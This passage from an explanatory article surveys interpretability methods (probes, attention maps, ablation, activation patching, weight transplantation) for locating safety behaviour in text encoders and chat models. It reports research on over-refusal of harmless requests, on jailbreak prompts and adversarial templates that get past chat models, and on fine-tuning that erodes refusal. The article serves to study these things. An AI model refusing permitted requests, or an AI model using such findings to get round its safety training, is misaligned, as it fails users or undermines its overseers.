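Here *h_i* is the token's hidden state after layer *i*, N is the number of layers and *c* is the vector that the generator receives. Random variation in the scores was at most about 0.003, so most of these differences are real.

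The choice of layer affects which safety-related signals could reach the generator. If the generator receives only the last layer, a harmfulness signal that appears halfway through the encoder and then fades is lost. If it receives an average over all layers, the signal gets through in diluted form. Disabling the query, key and value layers late in the encoder would also do less damage with averaging, because the hidden states from earlier layers would arrive unchanged. A certain layer could therefore matter for safety in one generator but not in another that uses the same chat model.

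Wang and colleagues didn't measure safety, so their results don't show whether any such signal made a difference. They did test an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which scored 0.690 with the last layer, compared with 0.675 for the base model. These scores, like those in the similar comparison by Zeng and colleagues, measure how well the pictures fit ordinary prompts.

A generator may also need rather little of what it receives. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* tested this by replacing each token's vector with an average of that token's vectors from unrelated sentences. In the fullest version, the averages came only from sentences where the word had the same position as in the prompt, so they preserved the word's meaning and position but nothing about the words around it. For example, "kill" would have the same vector in "kill the process" and "kill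 the neighbour".

Three recent transformer-based generators worked well with these vectors without retraining. For most combinations of generator and benchmark, a judge model rated the resulting image as good as or better than the normal one at least 65% of the time. (It rated the normal image as good or better 70% to 90% of the time.) Older generators that use a U-Net, a convolutional design, failed almost completely, with corresponding rates of 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This may help explain why layer 0 did so badly for Wang and colleagues, who also used a U-Net. Mistral's token embeddings also contain no information about word order, because the model adds it only inside attention.

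The recent generators did worse when a prompt was long (41.5% to 57.0%) or asked for written words in the picture (24% to 37%). FLUX.2, the only one of the three that uses a Qwen3 language model as its encoder, had the lowest rate in both cases. Generators of this type may therefore depend on context more than the overall result suggests.

If a generator can combine "kill" with "neighbour" by itself, it can draw the violent scene even when nothing in the encoder's output marks the combination as harmful. An encoder that never combines the two words would then provide no protection. The experiment shows that generators can work without the additional information in the normal vectors, but they may still use it when it is present, so a harmfulness signal in those vectors could influence the picture. The prompts tested skills like counting, colours and spatial relations, so they would reveal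 little about how a generator responds to a harmful request.

*The Weight Is Over* (2026) replaced an image generator's 4-billion-weight text encoder with a small translator network attached to an embedding model that the user's device already runs. The replacement recovered much of the large encoder's quality. However, the translator might not reproduce every safety-related signal in the large encoder's vectors, and tests of image quality might not reveal the loss.

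### Encoders that make images safer

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of how much an encoder can affect the safety of a generator's images. They trained the same image generator on several versions of a dataset of about 8 million images, 1.2% of which an automatic classifier had labelled unsafe. Each trained generator made 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content such as violence, nudity or hate.

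When trained on the original data, the generator produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time. Removing all the training images that the classifier had flagged only reduced this to 16.6%. Almost all the unsafe images came from unsafe prompts, while safe prompts produced them only about 1% of the time. To find out whether the encoder was partly responsible, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the generator with two other encoders, an ordinary CLIP model and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe content in its vectors.

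| Text encoder | Unsafe images, filtered data | Unsafe images, original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Friedrich and colleagues emphasise that SafeCLIP lowers the rate by 42% compared with T5-Gemma, the original encoder. But T5-Gemma is a different type of model, so part of that difference may not come from safety training. Ordinary CLIP is the better comparison because it has the same architecture as SafeCLIP. Compared with CLIP, SafeCLIP lowers the rate by 5.1 percentage points, or about 35%, which is still a large effect, with almost no loss of image quality.

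The paper calls the 16.6% an "irreducible" floor and attributes much of it to the encoder. The comparison supports this only in part, since 9.6% of the images were unsafe even with SafeCLIP. The generator matters too. In another experiment, the encoder stayed the same while the generator was trained further on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which the classifier flagged as unsafe, and the share of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The absolute numbers also depend on the classifier. Across four classifiers, the share of unsafe images from the filtered-data generator ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, though filtering the data made the images safer according to all four.

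SafeCLIP shows that an encoder can reduce harm without refusing. The encoder still outputs vectors for an unsafe prompt, and the generator still draws a picture, but the picture is less likely to be unsafe. Like the earlier tests of ShieldCLIP, the comparison covered whole encoders, so it can't show whether the change was in the query, key and value layers, the MLPs or all of them.

Other defences, such as the operation in *Keep It CALM*, leave the encoder unchanged and alter its vectors before the generator receives them. Any resulting improvement in image safety comes from this added step.

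### Filters built on an encoder

A system can use an encoder to refuse prompts if its developers add something that makes the decision, such as the output layer of a BERT-based filter and a score threshold above which the software rejects a prompt. Lowering the threshold makes the system refuse more prompts without changing any of the encoder's weights, including those in its value layers.

Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, Latent Guard, from the hidden states of chat models. It uses a score like the one above, with averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It calculates the score at the last token of the request, averages it over all layers and flags the request if the result is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion weights trained specifically to detect unsafe requests.

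With hidden states from Qwen2, Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 on two of three kinds of request. It detected 75.0% of harmful requests that used persuasive wording to get past the chat model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also recognised as harmless 91.6% of the harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused, while Llama Guard 3 recognised half. Llama Guard 3 did better on harmful requests inside adversarial templates, detecting 91.4% compared with Latent Guard's 53.5%.

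Latent Guard needs only the hidden states up to the end of the request, which a chat model also computes when it serves as a text encoder. An image generator could therefore run a similar check with almost no extra computation, though it might not work as well. The averages would have to come from prompts encoded in the same way as the generator's prompts, and requests for pictures may differ from the requests for text that Zhao and colleagues tested.

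Friedrich and colleagues suggest that filtering prompts as well as training data would reduce the share of unsafe images to about 1%. That is the rate of unsafe images from safe prompts, so the estimate assumes a filter that catches every unsafe prompt. Latent Guard's results on templates and Llama Guard 3's on persuasion both fall far short of that.

### Key and value layers outside the encoder

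Image generators have query, key and value layers of their own, and it is easy to confuse these with the encoder's. In the U-Net generators that Wang and colleagues trained, the encoder's vectors enter through cross-attention, a form of attention in which the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. If Z contains the generator's current vectors for the parts of the picture and C contains the vectors from the text encoder, then

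Q = ZW_Q, K = CW_K, V = CW_V

The generator uses a query for each part of the picture to find relevant words, then takes information from those words' values. The key and value layers process the text after the encoder has finished, but they belong to the generator and were trained as it learned to make pictures.

To remove a concept such as nudity or a particular artist's style from an image generator, some methods edit the key and value matrices in the generator's cross-attention layers. If the generator then stops drawing the concept, its response to the text encoder's vectors has changed. The encoder still produces the same vectors, so the result is not evidence about what the encoder's own key and value layers do.

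Newer generators make the confusion even easier, because many have no separate cross-attention. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, Krea 2 joins the text and image vectors into one sequence and runs ordinary attention over all of them. In this single-stream design, the same query, key and value layers process both text and image. Lee and colleagues also tried a dual-stream design, in which the text has its own attention weights inside the generator. These weights could reasonably be called "text query, key and value layers", but they are not part of the text encoder either. Anyone reporting that safety "sits in the key and value layers" of an image system needs to specify which network they mean, because the phrase could refer to any of these matrices.

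## What does it show if harmful prompts can be told apart at a layer?

If harmful and harmless prompts can be told apart at a layer, the layer contains information that varies with harm or with something that usually accompanies it, such as topic or wording. At best, this supports the first of the four readings, that the layer contains a harmfulness signal. The signal may have come from an earlier layer, and the encoder's behaviour may not depend on it.

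Researchers have looked for differences between harmful and harmless prompts by examining attention weights, comparing hidden states, and training simple classifiers, called probes, on hidden states. Attention weights provide the weakest evidence of the three.

### Attention maps

An attention map displays a head's attention weights, often by shading words with more weight darker. If "bomb" is very dark, it has a high weight in that head, but this doesn't establish that the word made the model treat the prompt as harmful.

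The invented head from the earlier example shows one problem with this. In both "kill the process" and "kill the neighbour", the position of "kill" gives the last word a weight of 0.787. The two attention maps are identical even though the head's outputs are opposite, because a map shows how much weight each position gets but not what information the head takes from it.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly in BiLSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. If attention explained the predictions, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither was consistently true. The average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based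 measure of importance was about 0.4 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model gave a lot of weight to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raised two objections in *Attention is not not Explanation*. First, a model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so a trained model might never produce weights chosen by hand for a single review. Second, an explanation isn't wrong just because another one is possible.

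They also tested the effect of forcing all the attention weights to be equal. This barely affected a news classifier (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960), so that task can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then put different sets of weights into a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions using different attention. On a similar task about anaemia, however, those alternative weights worked as well as the learned ones.

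The two papers are largely compatible. Learned attention weights contain information about which words matter, but an attention map alone doesn't establish that a particular word caused a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead recommends input saliency methods, which are designed to estimate how much each input word affects the output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

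Neither experiment used a transformer, but one of Jain and Wallace's explanations also applies to transformers. Their attention layer worked on hidden states that could already contain information from the whole text. In a transformer, this is true from the second layer onwards, so a high attention weight on the position of "bomb" doesn't necessarily mean that the head is using the word "bomb".

### Comparing hidden states

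Hidden states reflect both which tokens the attention heads attend to and what those heads output. Researchers can compare hidden states by calculating the average cosine similarity between pairs of harmless prompts, then between pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. If the mixed pairs are less similar, something in the hidden states differs between the two groups.

Another way is to take the difference of means:

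r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The harmful and harmless averages must come from the same layer and token position. Their difference, r, is a direction in hidden-state space. To classify a new prompt, one takes the dot product of its hidden state with r and checks whether the value is closer to that of the harmful or the harmless average.

Average cosine similarity can miss a difference that r would reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden states have three components. The first is always 10. The second is +3 or −3 depending on the topic, and both topics are equally common in the two groups. The third is +0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones. The difference of means is (0, 0, 1), which separates the groups perfectly. But the average cosine similarity is 0.918 for two harmless prompts and 0.913 for a mixed pair, which would look almost the same on a graph.

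The difference of means has the opposite weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the harmful prompts are longer or more often start with "How to", r includes those differences.

### The "safety layers" study

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues used cosine similarity to argue that chat models have a band of "safety layers" in the middle. They studied Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. They put every question into the same template, so the last token before the reply was always a colon. Since its embedding was the same for every question, any difference at that position had to come from the layers.

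Li and colleagues used 100 normal and 100 malicious questions and drew 500 random pairs of each kind. After every layer, they compared the hidden states of the last token. In the first few layers, mixed pairs (one normal question and one malicious) were about as similar as pairs of normal questions. In the middle layers, a gap opened between the two, widened quickly and then levelled off. The pre-trained versions of three of the models, from before safety training, showed no noticeable gap at any layer. The developers of Phi-3 hadn't released a pre-trained version. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the safety layers.

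The gap gave only a rough location, so they set the boundaries by a second method. They multiplied all the weights in a range of consecutive layers by a constant near 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless questions the model then refused. The questions contained dangerous-sounding verbs, so some refusals were likely. The number of malicious questions the models answered was less useful, because it was already low and hardly changed when the range moved by a layer.

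Llama 2 normally refused 169 of the 721 questions. Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by 1.15, starting at layer 9 (counting from 0), and varied where the range ended. The model refused 187 questions when the range ended at layer 12, 227 at layer 13, 237 at layer 14, 218 at layer 15 and 219 at layer 16, so they chose 14 as the upper boundary. They then kept that boundary and moved the start down. The model refused 263 questions when the range started at layer 8, 268 at layer 7, 297 at layer 6, 189 at layer 5 and 202 at layer 4. By this definition, the safety layers of Llama 2 are layers 6 to 14.

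Next, they tested whether these layers could protect a model during fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Even harmless data can make a chat model more likely to answer malicious questions. The table gives the share of 520 malicious questions that each model answered before and after training on 1,000 harmless examples. "Frozen" layers kept their original weights.

| Model | Safety layers | Before | No layers frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
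|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6–14 | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in all four models, and scores on the new task and on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. In Llama 3, freezing the seven safety layers protected the model much more than freezing the 19 later layers, so the benefit didn't come simply from training fewer weights. The protection was weaker when the new data included malicious examples. With 200 of them added to 1,000 normal ones, Llama 2 answered 68.3% of the malicious questions with the safety layers frozen and 93.5% without freezing them.

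The scaling and freezing experiments are good evidence that these layers matter for refusal in these models. But they treated each layer as a whole, including its MLP and output projection, so they can't show that the query, key and value layers were responsible. The location of the safety layers also depends on the method used to find them. Another team, which removed layers and measured the damage, found entirely different safety layers in Llama 2, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

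The cosine gap by itself shows much less, and it may not concern the recognition of harm. The colon comes after the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at such closing tokens group by refusal more than by harm. Li and colleagues link the high similarity between malicious questions to the fixed phrases these models use to start a refusal. If the gap reflects a coming refusal, it would be absent from pre-trained models that hadn't learned to refuse. Such models could still contain a harmfulness signal, as *Keep It CALM* suggests for CLIP and T5. A gap could also appear at the token that CLIP's text encoder adds to the end of every prompt, but it couldn't reflect a coming refusal because CLIP never learned to refuse.

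Li and colleagues argued that if the gap only reflected the different kinds of text in the two sets, it would appear in the earliest layers, and in pre-trained models too. The first argument is weak. The last token starts out identical for all questions, and differences in wording can reach it only through attention, so we should expect a delay whether the sets differ in wording or in harm. The absence of a gap in pre-trained models is better evidence, although refusal would also explain it.

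The paper also uses attention maps from two of the models. Before the safety layers, most of the attention was on words like "how" and "the", and after them it was on the key phrases of the question. From this and other observations, Li and colleagues propose that a model first registers the sentence, then detects malicious intent and finally analyses the meaning. The maps add little support for the middle stage, because they covered only a few questions, such as "How to rob a bank" and "Who is the president of America", and showed the same pattern for harmful and harmless ones.

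### Linear probes and over-refusal

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples instead of calculating it from averages. One common form gives the probability that a prompt is harmful as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is the hidden state, and training sets the weights *w* and the number *b*. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that weren't in its training data. A probe can learn to ignore components that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so it often separates two groups better than the difference of means does.

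Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, combined probes with Li and colleagues' cosine method to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Using 500 random pairs of each kind, they again found a gap between normal and mixed pairs that opened in the middle layers. However, the malicious prompts came from jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into answering, and the normal ones came from an ordinary instruction dataset, so the two sets probably differed in style as well as in harm.

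They then compared malicious prompts with harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. These over-refusal prompts were more similar to the malicious prompts than normal prompts were. Probes trained on 100 malicious and 100 normal prompts separated those two groups well, but classified over-refusal prompts much like malicious ones. Using 1,000 prompts of each kind gave the same result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't effectively distinguish over-refusal prompts from malicious ones. The probe results don't establish this, because the probes weren't trained on harmless prompts that sound alarming. A probe that had learned to detect alarming words would make the same mistakes even if the hidden states also encoded whether a prompt was malicious. Training a probe to separate over-refusal prompts from malicious ones would be a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues' filter,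 which used hidden states from an earlier Qwen model, correctly classified most wrongly refused requests as harmless, which gives some reason to expect such a probe to succeed.

### Does the probe detect harm or wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give the clearest evidence that probes can respond to wording rather than harm. They trained probes on the last layer of several chat models, using one malicious and one harmless dataset for each probe. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but often fell sharply on other datasets. For example, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that scored 99.5% on its own datasets detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

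A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, scoring between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. When harmful prompts are this easy to tell apart by their wording, a high probe score is very weak evidence of what the model has computed.

In another experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The prompts were now harmless, but the probes still classified most of them as malicious. On AdvBench, the Llama 3.1 probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. Individual words mattered too, since probes wrongly flagged 40%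 to 80% of a set of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

This shows that the probes relied on wording, but the models may still represent harm. If two datasets differ in both style and harm, a probe can succeed by using whichever is easier to read. To prevent this, a researcher can use harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. An ideal pair contains exactly the same words:

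- "How to stop him when he tries to hurt me"
- "How to hurt him when he tries to stop me"

The average of the token embeddings is the same for both prompts, even if the encoder adds position information, so no classifier that receives only this average can tell them apart. If a probe at a later layer can tell the prompts apart in many new pairs of this kind, the layers in between must have combined the words in a way that depends on their order. The training prompts also need to be matched, or the probe may learn wording again and miss a harmfulness signal that is there.

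Perfect pairs are hard to write in large numbers, so a second check is to train a baseline probe on the input embeddings. In an invented example, half the prompts in a test set are harmful and half are harmless, so guessing would score about 50%. If a probe at layer 12 scores 94% and the baseline probe scores 90%, the input embeddings alone are enough to get most of the improvement over guessing.

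| Classifier (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | none |
| Probe on the average input embedding | 90% | 40 points |
| Probe at layer 12 | 94% | 44 points |

The vocabulary alone is enough for 40 of the 44 points, so the layers between contribute little to the probe's success. However, this comparison can't rule out that the layer-12 probe uses different information to classify the same prompts correctly. Testing both on pairs of prompts matched on vocabulary would help to settle this. The baseline would score 50% by construction, and the score at layer 12 would show whether that probe had any other information to use.

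The baseline must use the embeddings of the whole prompt. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a baseline that used only the final colon would score 50%, because the colon's embedding is the same for every prompt. Almost any result at a later layer would then look like evidence that the layers detect harmfulness, even if attention had only copied the word "bomb" to the last position.

### Control tasks

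A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by giving the same probe a control task with random labels. Its probes identified parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

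A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

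Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Similarly, the layer where a harm probe scores highest may just be the one where alarming words are easiest to identify.

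A probe that classifies whole prompts needs a different control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls that could be adapted for this. Its probes were trained to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Hidden states from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave all the hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. For harm probes, the labels could be shuffled within each topic instead. If a probe did no better with the real labels than with these shuffled ones, it would probably have learned only the topics.

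There are objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they can be trivial and unlike natural language, since the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method appeared to be the least selective of the probes it compared, although its other tests had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Even if that is right, high selectivity doesn't show where the property was computed.

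### Did the layer produce the signal?

A signal that a probe can read at layer 12 may have been in the residual stream since an earlier layer. To find out what layer 12 contributed, one can compare its own output with the stream before it. The difference of means makes this easy, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

r_after = r_before + r_attention + r_MLP

r_attention and r_MLP are the differences between the harmful and harmless averages of what the layer's attention and MLP add to the stream. BERT also rescales the stream after each addition, so the equation isn't exact for BERT. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the harmful and harmless averages are 3.6 apart along r_after before layer 12, and that attention adds 0.1 and the MLP adds 0.3, making them 4.0 apart after it. Then 90% of the difference was present before the layer. A probe at layer 12 would succeed,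 but the layer's attention would have contributed very little to the difference.

Probing the queries, keys or values directly doesn't help to show where the signal came from. A query is the layer's normalised input *h* multiplied by W_Q, so the score that a linear probe with weights *w* gives it is

(hW_Q)w = h(W_Qw)

A linear probe on the queries with weights w is also a linear probe on the layer's input, with weights W_Qw. A linear probe on the input can therefore detect anything that one on the queries can, and the same is true of keys and values. (A probe on the queries may still score a little higher in practice, because a head's queries have fewer components and the probe is less likely to overfit.) If the harmfulness signal is in the stream, it will usually be in the outputs of these three matrices too, unless they remove it, so the first of the four readings is easy to satisfy for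 them.

New information can appear at a position once a head has combined values from several positions. But even a clear difference between a head's outputs for harmful and harmless prompts may come from copying. If an earlier layer has already marked the position of "bomb" as harmful, a head can move that mark to the last token without computing anything about harm. Probing all the positions before the layer would reveal this, because the signal would already be there.

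A probe may also read a signal that the model never uses. In the example with three components, suppose every later matrix that receives the hidden state multiplies the third component by zero. A probe would still separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but removing the component would not change the output. Finding out whether a signal affects behaviour requires changing it and observing the result, as in ablation and activation patching.

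## How does one test whether a layer causes a behaviour?

To test whether a layer causes a behaviour, a researcher changes what the layer does, leaves the rest of the system alone and checks whether the behaviour changes. Ablation disables the layer, activation patching replaces its activations with those from a run on another prompt, and weight transplantation copies its weights into a model that lacks the behaviour. These methods test different things, and each can give misleading results.

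### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a part of the model. The simplest version, zero ablation, replaces the part's output with zeros, which can disrupt later parts of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head outputs 5.8 for harmful prompts and 4.2 for harmless ones, and that the next MLP works properly only when it receives something close to 5. An output of 0 removes the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it also disrupts the MLP on every prompt. Mean ablation instead uses the average output over many prompts, which is 5.0 if both kinds are equally common. This removes the difference and still gives the MLP a usable input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero isn't special.

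A third variant gives every token the same attention weight. The head still passes on the values, so this tests only whether the attention pattern matters. In the earlier "kill the neighbour" example, uniform attention is equivalent to setting W_Q to zero, while zero ablation is equivalent to setting W_V to zero, so the two variants can lead to different conclusions about whether the head matters. A report that "ablating the head" had no effect is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the variant.

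A large effect may come from a general function of the layer, or from giving later layers a value they never normally receive. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate replies, compares each inserted activation with the normal range for that component and flags large effects that come from unusual values. Disabling a layer can also have little effect even though the layer matters, because another layer compensates for it.

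### Activation patching in two directions

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces chosen activations with the saved ones.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Components that register an English sentence about a location do the same thing in both runs, so the patch does not change them. Patching between the English sentence and its Italian translation would find components that deal with the language. To find components that deal with harm, the two prompts should differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible.

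Copying activations from a harmless run into a harmful one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Copying them from a harmful run into a harmless one, which they call denoising, tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ completely. Suppose heads A and B are both active on a harmful prompt and inactive on a harmless one, and a later MLP marks the prompt as harmful depending on their outputs. The researcher patches only head A.

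| What the MLP needs | A's harmless output in the harmful run | A's harmful output in the harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | the mark disappears | no mark appears |
| At least one head active | the mark remains | a mark appears |

An MLP may read from two attention heads, A and B. If it needs both, A is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. If either head is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary. In either case, a researcher who only removed A's contribution, or only restored it, could miss the head.

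Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for this discrepancy. If the mark counts as 1 and its absence as 0, then

interaction = (fall when A is removed from the harmful run) − (rise when A is added to the harmless run)

The interaction is 1 − 0 = 1 when the MLP needs both heads and 0 − 1 = −1 when either head is enough. It is zero if A's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

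Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by their effect in each direction. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. This is a good reason to use closely matched pairs, but such pairs can also hide components. In one well-studied task, where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people received something, swapping the names would have pushed four heads known to contribute out of the top 26.

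A researcher also can't estimate the effect of disabling several layers by summing the effects of disabling each one. On the same task, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to be involved lowered the model's score by about 4.8, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7.

### What patching attributes to a layer

Patching the hidden state after layer 9 tests the combined effect of all the layers up to that point. Patching only the values computed in layer 9 is more precise, although those values also depend on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Copying a query layer from one model to another can cause a mismatch between queries and keys, but patching queries within one model can't, because both runs use the same key layer.

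An attention layer can be necessary for a behaviour and still fail the test for sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next MLP combines the two words. If the other prompt consists of random words, the test for necessity finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. The test for sufficiency finds only the neuron, because the copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". The same would happen in a causal encoder that processes "kill the neighbour" if attention copied "kill" to the position of the last word and the MLP combined the two.

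A related method, path patching, changes what one component passes to a single later component. It could show whether a value layer in layer 3 affects the output directly or by changing which words a head in layer 7 attends to.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the details of patching change the result. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of writing a second prompt. In GPT-2 XL, this made the MLPs around layer 16 look especially important for recalling facts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in a similar word, the peak in measured importance was a fifth to a half as high. The noise also seems to have disrupted the model. In a smaller GPT-2, the heads that pick out the correct name normally gave it an average weight of 0.58. With noise, they gave it 0.26 and the wrong name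 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever possible.

They also found that patching several neighbouring layers at once makes an effect look more concentrated than it is. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the separate effects. Similarly, an experiment on a range of layers, such as Li and colleagues' "safety layers", doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

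Patching a single direction in the hidden states, such as a refusal direction, poses an additional problem because the patch may work through a normally inactive pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of this, although researchers disagree about how common it is.

### Patching a text encoder

For chat models, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong next words. A text encoder doesn't score words, so researchers have to take the measurement from the system that uses its vectors. *Padding Tone* (2025) shows how this works with image generators.

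The experiment tested whether generators use the padding tokens in short prompts. Encoding a prompt that consisted entirely of padding gave vectors with no information about any real prompt. These "clean" vectors then replaced some of the vectors of a normal prompt. Replacing those at the padding positions tested whether the padding was necessary, and replacing those of the prompt's own words tested whether the padding was sufficient. The generator's weights stayed the same.

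Each condition had 5,000 images, generated from 500 prompts with 10 random seeds each. CLIP was used to measure how well each image matched its prompt. The table gives the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) between the altered and the normal images. The KID is close to zero if the two sets of images are very similar.

| Generator | Encoder during image training | Padding vectors replaced | Word vectors replaced |
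|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the three generators with frozen encoders, replacing the padding vectors made almost no difference, and images made from the padding alone had little to do with the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL, which also has a frozen encoder, showed the same pattern in its CLIP scores. LDM and LLaMA-UNet, whose developers had trained the encoder for image generation, produced recognisable images from the padding alone. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding was more useful than the words.

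Two generators are too few to establish that training the encoder made the difference, but another test supports that explanation. When the researchers gradually reduced the strength of LLaMA-UNet's additional training, fewer padding positions carried usable information.

The test shows only that the generators made little use of the padding vectors. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that frozen encoders put no meaningful information into the padding. The padding might contain information in a form the generators never learned to use, and earlier work did find information about the prompt in CLIP's padding positions.

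A second experiment replaced vectors inside the generator, before every attention block and at every step. This time FLUX did use the padding. Images made from the padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for normal images and 0.10 for entirely clean padding. FLUX processes text and image vectors together, so it had evidently written information into the padding positions itself. A researcher who intervened only inside the generator could easily have attributed that information to the encoder.

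*Padding Tone* replaced encoder outputs at chosen positions, so its results can't show which layer causes an effect, and it didn't measure safety. But its method of judging an effect from the images would also work for changes to a query, key or value layer.

### Weight transplantation

Weight transplantation tests whether a part of a safety-trained model is enough to produce the behaviour in a model without that training. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of language models. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but only one was safety-trained. They copied either all of its attention matrices or all of its MLPs into the other model, and also tried smaller groups of layers. They counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything hasn't gained the ability to tell the two apart.

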